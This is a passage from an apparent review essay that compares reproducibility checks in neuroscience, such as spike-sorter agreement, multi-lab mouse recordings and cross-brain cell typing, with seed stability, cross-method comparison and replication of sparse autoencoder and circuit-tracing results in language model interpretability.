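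The experts' choices partly support the consensus rule. Among the KiloSort2 units that at least one other sorter also found, 85% matched a unit on the first expert's list and 90% matched one on the second's. Among the units that only KiloSort2 found, the figures were 19% and 24%. If the experts were right, roughly a fifth of the units that a consensus rule would discard were real neurons.

However, the experts are not ground truth, since at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree about a unit, and they may agree only because they learned the same habits. Their 64% is most useful as a benchmark for how much disagreement laboratories already accept when people sort by hand.

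### Rerunning one sorter

Barnett, Magland and Greengard (2016), in *Validation of neural spike sorting algorithms without ground-truth information*, measured how stable a unit is when the same sorter runs more than once. They defined stability as twice the number of spikes that the unit's two versions share, divided by the sum of the two versions' spike counts. If one run gives a unit 1,000 spikes, another gives it 800, and 720 appear in both, the stability is 1,440/1,800, or 0.80.

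One test used a standard clustering method, which begins with random guesses, to sort 6,901 spikes from a rat's motor cortex into eight clusters. When each run made one attempt, the average stability of the clusters ranged from 63% to 95%. When each run made 100 attempts and kept the best, every cluster reached 100%. The algorithm then gave practically the same answer every time, so the score no longer indicated whether the answer was right.

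Barnett and colleagues also produced a stable answer they knew was wrong. They took three well-separated clusters and set the algorithm to find four, which made it cut the largest cluster in half. They divided the spikes into three random groups, ran the algorithm on each of the first two, and compared how the two results labelled the third. With 1,584 spikes, the false halves had a stability of about 87%. With 100 times as many spikes, it rose to about 98%, because the algorithm made the cut in nearly the same place each time. Wrongly merged clusters can be just as stable. When Barnett and colleagues asked for only four clusters in the rat data, all four were very stable, although the data clearly contained more kinds of spike.

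Changing the data gave a better test. Barnett and colleagues added the natural variation among the spikes in each cluster to those spikes a second time, which pushed some of them across the false boundary. The stability of the false halves fell to between 73% and 79%, regardless of the number of spikes. For whole recordings, they either reversed the noise or added extra spikes at known times. In simulations, neurons that were unstable under these changes were never sorted accurately, but one fairly stable neuron was sorted with only 80% accuracy. They conclude that stability is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient.

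### SAEs that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Because latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose matched them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, the weights that determine when each latent activates. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

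On Pythia-160M, a small language model, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30%. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training.

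Many of the unshared latents still seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic label scored 0.87 for predicting when it would activate. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. On average, latents that appeared in more runs had better label scores, but a good label did not guarantee that a latent would appear again. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

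### How often a latent comes back

Comparing two runs can show that a latent is missing from one of them, but not how often it would appear in other runs. To measure this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. Each SAE was trained on the same billion activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order.

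For each latent in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues searched the SAEs from the 95 other runs for a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The latent's reappearance rate is the share of those runs that contain a match. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

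The average rate was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. About 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. Longer training lowered the unstable share only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

These results look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two teams used different models, dictionary sizes and definitions. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match as well. It is sensible to report several measures, including this stricter one, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does. The threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), where Leask, Bussmann and colleagues chose it for GPT-2 after some exploration and used 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B.

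To see how much the stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of GPT-2. The average unstable latent is active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for a stable one, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing a large number of unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction and made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next word. Removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage.

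This is partly to be expected, because training rewards good reconstruction and so only weakly constrains latents that contribute little to it. The test also averages over ordinary text, so a rare feature could be very important on the few inputs where it is active and still hardly affect the average.

Unstable latents are also more likely than stable ones to respond to parts of words, and less likely to respond to phrases. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the labels for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to the phrase "no longer" and similar expressions.

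Training 96 SAEs would take a lot of compute for a large model, but it may not be necessary. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable latent from an SAE on the small model Pythia-70m, the classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more ways to place them.

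### When two answers fit equally well

Runs may disagree partly because the data allow more than one answer. For example, a model might have two neurons whose activations fall on eight equally common points, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. One SAE could learn four latents that point right, up, left and down, while another could fit the data equally well with four latents that point along the diagonals.

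The upright SAE can rebuild four of the eight points with one latent each, at an activation of 1. The other four points each need two latents, with activations of 0.71 that sum to 1.41. The diagonal SAE needs two latents for each of the first four points and one for each of the others. Both SAEs have zero error, use 1.5 latents on average, and have the same average sparsity penalty. More data of the same kind would not favour either of them, so which one training produces depends on the random seed. The individual directions are not identifiable, although both SAEs correctly find the plane that contains them.

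Sparsity can determine which SAE training favours if the data have the right structure. If the data contained only the four points on the axes, the upright SAE would need one active latent to represent each point and the diagonal SAE would need two, so training would favour the upright one.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same ambiguity in GPT-2. Unstable latents effectively used 59% to 65% of the dimensions available to them, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The subspace that best captured the unstable latents from one run also captured those from other runs almost as well. The individual directions change from run to run but stay in much the same subspace.

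They also built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, and the latents matched them poorly, although all 20 were real. An unstable latent can therefore reflect real structure that the SAE can divide up in more than one way.

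Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in GPT-2. The region also takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, so it shows only very roughly where some features may lie, and not what they are or how many there are.

### Whether matched latents do the same thing

The usual threshold can also match latents from two runs that respond differently to the same inputs. In the circle example, each upright direction is 45 degrees from the nearest diagonal one, a cosine similarity of 0.71, so all four latents would count as found in both runs.

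Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents are active on the same text. For stable latents, the typical correlation between a latent and its best match in another run was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. So in these SAEs, most latents that count as stable seem to respond to the same text in each run.

Matched latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different seeds may still affect the model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with SAEs trained on two image models. Li removed a latent's contribution from the activations, did the same separately for its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A match passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the original latent's change. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending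 on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

Li gave every sampled latent a partner, even when the match was poor, so many of the failures are probably latents with no real counterpart. A simple rule based on encoder and decoder directions predicted the results with errors on at most 3.4% of pairs. But the rule required a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 and an encoder similarity of at least 0.71. If language models behave similarly, many latents that pass the usual threshold of 0.7 are not interchangeable.

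### A consistency score tested against known features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. They propose a score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). To compute it, researchers pair the latents of two runs one to one and average the absolute cosine similarities of their decoder directions. A score of 1 means the two runs learned the same directions, ignoring sign. If each dictionary had only four latents and the similarities were 0.98, 0.95, 0.87 and 0.20, the score would be 0.75.

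Song and colleagues also describe conditions under which two runs must learn the same dictionary. Each activation has to be a combination of at most k features, and the SAE has to rebuild it perfectly with k latents. No two different combinations of k latents may produce the same activation (the spark condition), and the data must contain enough different combinations of features.

That last requirement is demanding. The theorem guarantees a unique answer for a suitable set of k × C² examples, where C is the number of ways to choose k active latents from the dictionary. With 16 latents and three active, C is 560 and the set has 940,800 examples. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, as in the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the size of the set is a number with more than 360 digits. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not show this. Song and colleagues therefore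 treat a high score on a real model as evidence of approximate consistency rather than proof of a unique answer.

The score for agreement between runs was also tested on artificial data, where the similarity between the latents and the true features could be measured. When the SAE had as many latents as there were features, the two measures rose and fell together during training. With 80 latents for 800 features, both were lower, at 0.75 for similarity to the true features and 0.60 for agreement between runs.

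The two measures diverged when the SAE had too many latents. With 160 latents for 80 features, similarity to the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can fit the same feature about equally well, so different runs produce different ones. The two scores are also slightly mismatched, because only 80 latents can be matched to the 80 features, so the 0.95 leaves out the other 80 latents, which the 0.77 includes. Still, an SAE can find nearly all the true features and agree only moderately with another run.

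In these tests, agreement between runs never greatly exceeded similarity to the ground truth, so Song and colleagues suggest using agreement as a practical lower bound on that similarity. This seems too optimistic for language models. Their artificial data did not include the parent and child features of SynthSAEBench, which cause feature absorption. Absorption lowers the training loss, so it should push every run towards the same wrong directions and raise agreement without improving accuracy. Song and colleagues also warn that a consistent dictionary can still misrepresent the model.

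On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Agreement was much higher for common latents than for rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active and 0.51 for the least. Latents with similar directions also received similar automatic labels. A language model rated label similarity at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant.

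The evidence conflicts on which kind of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven kinds. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiments, a ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, but it explained less of the variance in the activations than TopK did (83% versus 89%).

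The rankings may differ because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each kind of SAE its highest consistency, while the other two teams compared SAEs at similar levels of sparsity. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs also had many rarely active latents, which lower an average over the whole dictionary. Researchers should not use either ranking to choose an SAE until somebody applies both measures to the same SAEs.

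### Pooling several runs

Researchers can collect latents that reappear in almost every run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and selected the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. They used these as the starting point for a new SAE and trained it briefly.

The new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its score for sparse probing rose slightly, from 0.656 to 0.673, and its score for automatic labels rose from 0.818 to 0.850. An SAE built from the latents with the lowest reappearance rates did much worse, reconstructing the activations less well than an SAE that started from random directions and trained for the same short time.

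Pooling latents and keeping only the most repeatable ones probably loses some real structure, much as a consensus of spike sorters loses neurons with weak spikes. During the final training, some of the selected latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

### Errors that every run repeats

Pooling and consensus can remove mistakes that vary from run to run, but not mistakes that lower the training loss. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs two latents to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, which lowers the sparsity penalty because a blue square then needs only one latent. SAEs trained with different seeds could therefore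 all learn a "blue square" latent even though the model has no such feature.

Leask and colleagues found evidence that large SAEs combine simpler parts into single latents. They trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, but also electricity and words that begin with a capital E. When a language model received descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so most latents are probably not just combinations of these parts.

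Changing the dictionary size is a better test for such errors than changing the seed, because two runs of the same size could agree completely without revealing them. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, and found that 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller one. When they added latents like these to the smaller SAE one at a time, its reconstruction usually improved. One such latent responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had no latent for that phrase, and its errors were unusually large wherever the phrase occurred. So the smaller SAE had missed some information, while the 49,152-latent SAE had apparently combined features that should be separate. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features.

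Agreement can also come from the way researchers set up the runs. Archetypal SAEs are designed to be stable, and Li cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traced this stability to how the SAEs are initialised and to the metric used to measure it. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the latents easier to match. A fairer test would change the data order as well as the seed, and ideally the text too.

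### Comparing different decomposition methods

For language models, the equivalent of comparing different sorters is applying several decomposition methods to the same activations, but researchers have done this much less often.

Independent component analysis (ICA), an alternative to the SAE, looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of one another. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), ICA provably recovers a model's features if they are independent and combine linearly. Classical ICA also assumes exactly as many features as dimensions, which contradicts the superposition hypothesis. *ICA Lens* (2026) compares ICA components from language models with the closest decoder directions in public SAEs for the same layer. Some components have a close counterpart that seems to represent something related, but many match no single SAE direction well.

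The close matches are good evidence that the features are real, because ICA does not share the SAE's training loss and there is no obvious reason it would produce the same errors. The poor matches are harder to interpret. The ICA component might be spurious, the SAE might have missed a feature, or the SAE might have split a single ICA component into several latents.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) provides counts more like those in the SpikeInterface comparison. The study used an SAE to find 128 features in data from a discussion forum, then repeated the analysis with two older methods: k-means, which sorts items into clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

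| | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matches with SAE features | 83 | 76 |
| SAE features involved in splits or merges | 39 | 42 |
| Features of the other method involved in splits or merges | 35 | 44 |
| Found only by the SAE | 6 | 10 |
| Found only by the other method | 10 | 8 |

This agreement is far better than that among the six sorters. But the task was to describe forum posts with 128 fairly broad features, such as "therapy", which is much easier than finding tens of thousands of features inside a language model.

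*BrainExplore* (2025) applies several decomposition methods to recordings of the human visual system and measures the share of a list of hypotheses that the resulting patterns can explain. Adding a second ICA run with a different seed raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, while combining ICA with an SAE raised it by 2.1 points over the better of the two alone. The larger gain from combining methods is a reason to use several, but it does not show whether patterns found by more than one method are more likely to be real.

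SpikeInterface could check whether the units that spike sorters agreed on were real because the true neurons in its simulated recording were known. Interpretability researchers could do the same by running SAEs, ICA and other methods on SynthSAEBench, then counting how many of the agreed latents are true and how many true features only one method finds. The benchmark's correlated and hierarchical features would make this a fair test because they might lead different methods to make the same mistake.

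## Replication across laboratories, brains and models

Two runs that agree may have used the same recording from the same animal or, for SAEs, the same model and training texts. If a component exists more generally, other researchers should be able to find it in other animals. Neuroscientists have tested this on a large scale, for both recordings of neurons and cell types. Interpretability researchers have done much less of this testing, and some of their best-known results are about models that outsiders cannot examine.

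### Ten laboratories and one target

In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, the International Brain Laboratory describes an experiment that ten laboratories carried out with the same equipment, surgical instructions and software. They trained mice to turn a wheel that moved a striped pattern to the middle of a screen. They then inserted a Neuropixels probe at the same planned point and angle, so that it would pass through a visual area of the cortex, two parts of the hippocampus and two parts of the thalamus. The laboratories made 121 recordings.

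The researchers called a result reproducible if it did not differ systematically between laboratories. Results could vary a lot from mouse to mouse, as long as they varied about as much within a laboratory as between laboratories. In that case, an analyst could not tell which laboratory a single observation came from.

To test this, the researchers shuffled the laboratory labels many times and checked how often the shuffled data showed differences as large as the real ones. If this happened less than 1% of the time, they counted the result as a failure to reproduce. Researchers who run many tests usually apply a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. The collaboration did not, because a stricter threshold here would have made it easier to declare success.

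The probes' positions varied more than planned. After the recordings, the researchers imaged the brains and traced the dye that each probe had left. On average, the probes had entered the brain about 356 micrometres from the planned point and 7.5 degrees off the planned angle. Experimenters had moved some probes on purpose to avoid blood vessels, but this accounted for only about 104 micrometres of the displacement. Much of the rest probably came from locating places in the brain by landmarks on the skull, which do not line up exactly with the brain. The size of the error did not differ reliably between laboratories.

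An error of 356 micrometres is large for this kind of recording because a probe can detect a neuron's spikes only from up to roughly 50 micrometres away. Two probes 356 micrometres apart therefore record different cells. Several probes missed the parts of the thalamus they were meant to reach.

### What reproduced and what did not

Basic properties of the recordings reproduced well. The researchers compared five of them in each of the five regions: the number of usable neurons per electrode, firing rate, spike size, noise level and the strength of slower electrical waves. Only spike size in the visual area differed between laboratories. A classifier given all five properties could identify which brain region a recording came from, but not which laboratory. Its success with regions shows that the properties contained enough information for a classifier to use.

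Results about what the neurons respond to were less reliable. Neuroscientists often judge whether a brain region is involved in an event, such as the start of a movement, by the share of its neurons that change their firing around that time. The collaboration ran six tests of this kind. In the visual area, the share of neurons that responded to the stimulus differed between laboratories because it was higher in all four mice from one laboratory than in mice elsewhere.

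The researchers also compared how strongly neurons changed their firing, and some tests failed in the thalamus. In one thalamic region, neurons recorded at one laboratory showed no average change around the time of movement, while those recorded at another showed a large and consistent change. The researchers found no explanation in the behaviour of the mice, the movement of the wheel or the position of the neurons.

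A single laboratory would have had trouble noticing such problems. In the pooled data, for example, the share of neurons that responded to the start of a movement clearly differed from the share that distinguished left from right, but this difference was much less clear in any one laboratory's data.

Descriptions that used more of each neuron's behaviour replicated better. The researchers summarised each neuron in 32 numbers by predicting its activity from many variables at once, including the stimulus, the choice, the reward and the mouse's movements. From these numbers, a classifier identified the brain region with an F1 score of 0.35, but it identified the laboratory no better than chance, with a score of 0.14. This is only moderately reassuring, because a summary that distinguishes brain regions so roughly could also miss modest differences between laboratories.

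### The RIGOR rules

Before these comparisons, the collaboration chose which data to keep using ten rules called the Recording Inclusion Guidelines for Optimizing Reproducibility (RIGOR). Three of them apply to single units: the refractory test, the amplitude cutoff and a median spike size above 50 microvolts. The others apply to whole recordings. For example, a recording must have at least 0.1 good neurons per electrode channel in each region, median noise below 40 microvolts, and no sudden drift or epilepsy-like activity when a person inspects it.

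Of the 121 recordings, 18 were incomplete because hardware failed or the researchers could not image the brain. The researchers excluded another 16 under RIGOR, ten of them for noisy channels, and five more because the mouse completed fewer than 400 trials. That left 82 recordings with 5,312 neurons.

Many of the discarded recordings were clear outliers, so removing them made the laboratories look more alike. The researchers did not test whether other rules would have worked better, nor did they make the comparison with careful manual sorting that one reviewer had suggested. In the published reviews of *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, they explain that they had refined their software and quality scores while looking through hundreds of recordings and thousands of neurons. It would therefore be useful to test RIGOR on recordings that were not used to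 develop it.

The collaboration describes its results as an upper bound on how reproducible ordinary published findings are likely to be. All ten laboratories used the same spike sorting software and the same central process for locating the probes in the brain. Laboratories that choose their own sorters would probably agree less, since six sorters run on a single recording found few units in common.

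The study also compared distributions, since nobody can find the same neuron in another mouse. Two laboratories could report the same average firing rate even if many of their units were mixtures of several neurons. Claims about cell types allow a stricter test, because a real type should also appear in other brains.

### Finding a cell type again in other data

Cell types defined by gene expression are hard to compare across studies because laboratories use different equipment and give their clusters different names. *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data* (Crow, Paul and colleagues, 2018) introduced MetaNeighbor, a method that tests whether a cluster in one dataset can be used to identify a matching cluster in another, whatever their names.

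*The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* describes the procedure. The researcher selects about 1,000 genes whose activity varies most between cells and uses them to calculate how similar each pair of cells is. The researcher then hides the labels in one dataset and predicts them from the labelled cells in the others. A cell gets a high score for a type if it resembles the cells of that type in the other datasets.

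The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen cell of the right type scores higher than a randomly chosen cell of another type. Guessing would give 0.5. Suppose two cells of the right type score 0.9 and 0.6, and three cells of other types score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The cell of the right type scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

This score can be misleadingly high when the comparison includes very different cells. Almost any two clusters of inhibitory neurons will look like a good match if most of the remaining cells are excitatory. A stricter version compares only the best-matching cluster with the second best. *How many markers are needed to robustly determine a cell's type?* keeps a match only if this stricter score is above 0.7 in both directions, with each dataset in turn used to predict the other. Checking both directions helps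 when one dataset has a single broad cluster where the other has three narrow ones.

Crow and colleagues first tried MetaNeighbor on eight varied datasets, then applied it to 45 newly proposed interneuron subtypes. They found evidence of replication for 24. The other 21 are not necessarily false, since a rare type may be missing from the other datasets, but accepting them would mean relying on the original papers alone.

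Larger projects have since used MetaNeighbor. *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex*, for example, used a modified version to compare clusters across seven datasets. However, MetaNeighbor cannot detect errors that every laboratory makes. If two common kinds of cell often stick together as doublets, the resulting false cluster could replicate well.

### Matching two fly brains

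The hemibrain is a wiring map of about half of one fly's brain. Its makers called the boundaries between fly cell types "inherently subjective" and used the map to propose thousands of new types. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested these proposals on FlyWire, a map of all 139,255 neurons in another fly's brain. They treated each hemibrain type as a prediction that both halves of the second brain would contain a distinct group of cells with the same properties.

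Researchers first aligned the hemibrain and FlyWire reconstructions and scored how closely each hemibrain neuron resembled the FlyWire neurons in shape. They then reviewed the possible matches between cell types by hand and accepted only those they were confident about. For difficult cases, they also compared the cells' connections to other neurons.

Almost all the individual neurons had a counterpart. From a sample that they checked by hand, Schlegel and colleagues estimate that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a FlyWire neuron of very similar shape. The proposed types did much worse:

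| Result for the 5,235 hemibrain types | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found again as proposed | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging or splitting types | 664 | 13% |
| Not reliably found | 1,651 | 32% |

Some of the failures occurred because the edge of the hemibrain volume had cut off neurons, but Schlegel and colleagues think most of the missing types reflect differences between individual flies. The hemibrain researchers had deliberately split types when they were unsure, expecting that others could easily merge them later, but many of the groups had to be taken apart and recombined. Even experts could not tell from a single brain which small differences between neurons would recur in another fly.

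Schlegel and colleagues therefore propose a new definition of a neuron type, based on comparing brains. Neurons form a type if each resembles a particular set of neurons in a second brain more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own brain. To apply this definition, they cluster neurons from the hemibrain and both halves of FlyWire together, then look for the smallest clusters that contain roughly equal numbers of neurons from all three.

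This gives researchers a reason to stop splitting at a particular point. One hemibrain type, AOTU063, has six neurons in each half-brain, all with much the same shape. Their connections divide them into the same two groups in all three half-brains, so the definition supports splitting the type. In another region, the method reduced 146 hemibrain types to 114. Of the hemibrain types in that region, 44% were unchanged, 23% needed splitting or merging, and 33% had their neurons recombined into different groups.

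Applied strictly, the requirement for equal numbers could reject some real cell types. Kenyon cells, for example, help flies remember odours. FlyWire has about 2,600 of them in each half of the brain, while the hemibrain has 1,917. One kind of Kenyon cell clearly exists in both flies but is almost twice as common in FlyWire.

Testing a cell type also takes more data than defining it. Outside the area that the hemibrain covers, Schlegel and colleagues could define types only from the two halves of the FlyWire brain. They checked this method in a region where the hemibrain provided a third half-brain. When they added it, 70% of the types stayed the same or needed only simple splits or merges. They recommend using at least three half-brains from more than one animal, because one fly's unusual features can appear on both sides of its brain.

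Strong connections also reappeared more often than weak ones. A connection of more than ten synapses between two cell types in one half-brain appeared in each of the others over 90% of the time. A connection with one synapse in the hemibrain appeared in a given half of FlyWire 42% of the time. Similarly, when researchers retrain an SAE, latents that activate often are more likely to reappear than those that activate rarely.

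### What counts as replication for a model

Unlike laboratories that record from different mice, teams that download the same open model don't have to deal with differences between subjects, because their copies are identical. The same text produces the same activations on every copy, apart from tiny rounding differences, so any difference in the teams' results must come from their analysis. Agreement between the teams shows only that the analysis is repeatable on that model, as it would if several laboratories had analysed the same recording.

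Interpretability researchers use the word "replication" for several things. Rerunning the original code on the original model can catch bugs and missing steps. Writing new code, collecting new text and training a new dictionary can show whether the result depended on the first team's choices. Only a test on a separately trained model, the closest equivalent to using another animal, shows whether the result holds for more than one network.

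Even rerunning code often fails. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI system that checks interpretability research by running its code, and reports that missing packages and mismatched array sizes are common problems. In one case, the system repeated an AI agent's study of how a model predicts acronyms. It identified an overlapping set of model components, but a score the agent had reported as 0.66 came out as 0.72 in all three checks. The difference is small, but reruns on the same model should not consistently differ from the original result without an explanation.

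AI agents could greatly reduce the effort replication takes. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce experiments from 16 published papers, then asked human experts and a language model to judge the results. They used the papers to benchmark the agents, so a failed reproduction might result from an agent's error. The same approach could test the papers if researchers first showed that an agent could reliably reproduce well-confirmed results.

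### Circuit tracing outside Anthropic

The most organised replication effort in interpretability concerns circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed at Anthropic. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer of the model and write to that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which shows which active latents influenced each other and the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated it on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic then released code for applying the method to open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

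Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, describe several implementations of the method in a joint report, which Lin (2025) announced in *The Residual Stream* in August 2025. Participants in an Anthropic programme wrote one for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to four billion parameters. EleutherAI independently wrote another, and Goodfire built its own for GPT-2.

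According to Lindsey and colleagues, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. On Gemma-2-2B, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated latents for Texas and then latents that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. This is good evidence that the method produces sensible results on models other than those used to develop it. It does not confirm what happens inside Haiku, and two of the joint report's lead authors also led the original work.

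The joint report also describes a problem that more replications of the same kind would not fix. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with operations like those of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain latents that respond to particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training for sparsity breaks the helix into pieces. If so, every team that trains a sparse transcoder will tend to find these lookup-table latents instead of the helix.

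Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* allows a more precise comparison, because researchers had already studied the same behaviour without a learned dictionary. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. The earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on 100 million tokens of web text and used this one prompt to select influential latents. It then varied the starting year to see how each latent affected the answer.

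The results agreed only in part. Some latents were active just before larger numbers in a sequence, as a "greater than" latent should be. But the most influential latent for the answer 18 promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire suggests there may be many similar latents for other ranges. The neurons in the earlier study adjusted their effect to the starting year much more smoothly.

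The two teams agree that GPT-2 Small compares the years, but they break the comparison into different parts. Goodfire's latents may result partly from sparse training and partly from Goodfire's choice to select them with a single prompt. Selecting latents across all the starting years would be a simple way to separate these explanations.

So far, few independent teams have retested a published claim about features with new data and a new dictionary. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for exploring latents, lists a community tool for replicating interpretability papers, but the tool is still in beta. One of the few teams to redo a published feature analysis found a serious flaw in it.

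### Latents that seemed to belong to one model

That analysis used a crosscoder, a type of SAE that Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024 to compare two models. It takes both models' activations on the same text as input and represents them with one set of latents. Each latent has a single activation but two decoder directions, one for each model. If one model's direction has shrunk to zero, the latent appears to exist only in the other model.

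Researchers used crosscoders to study how chat training changes a base model, which only continues text. They found "chat-only" latents with no direction in the base model, and suggested that these represented concepts learned during chat training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the analysis on the open base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They also found many apparently chat-only latents, but showed that the crosscoder's training penalty could make concepts present in both models look chat-only.

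The penalty for a latent is its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its chat and base directions. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's, and the latent's activation is 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.4, a base direction of length 0.15 would remove the base error but add 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the loss. A base direction of zero would add only the squared error, 0.15² = 0.0225. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and the concept appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

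Minder and colleagues call a second problem latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent whose two directions each have length 1, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that each have one direction of length 1. The total length is 2 either way, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. They found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions were identical.

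To find the false chat-only latents, they calculated how much of each latent to add to best match the base model's activations, and divided this by the amount that best matched the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the concept is absent from the base model. They did this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test.

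Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which does not penalise the length of the latents' directions. Most of its chat-only latents passed. They also added latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the BatchTopK latents ranked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. The same ranking was of no use with the original penalty.

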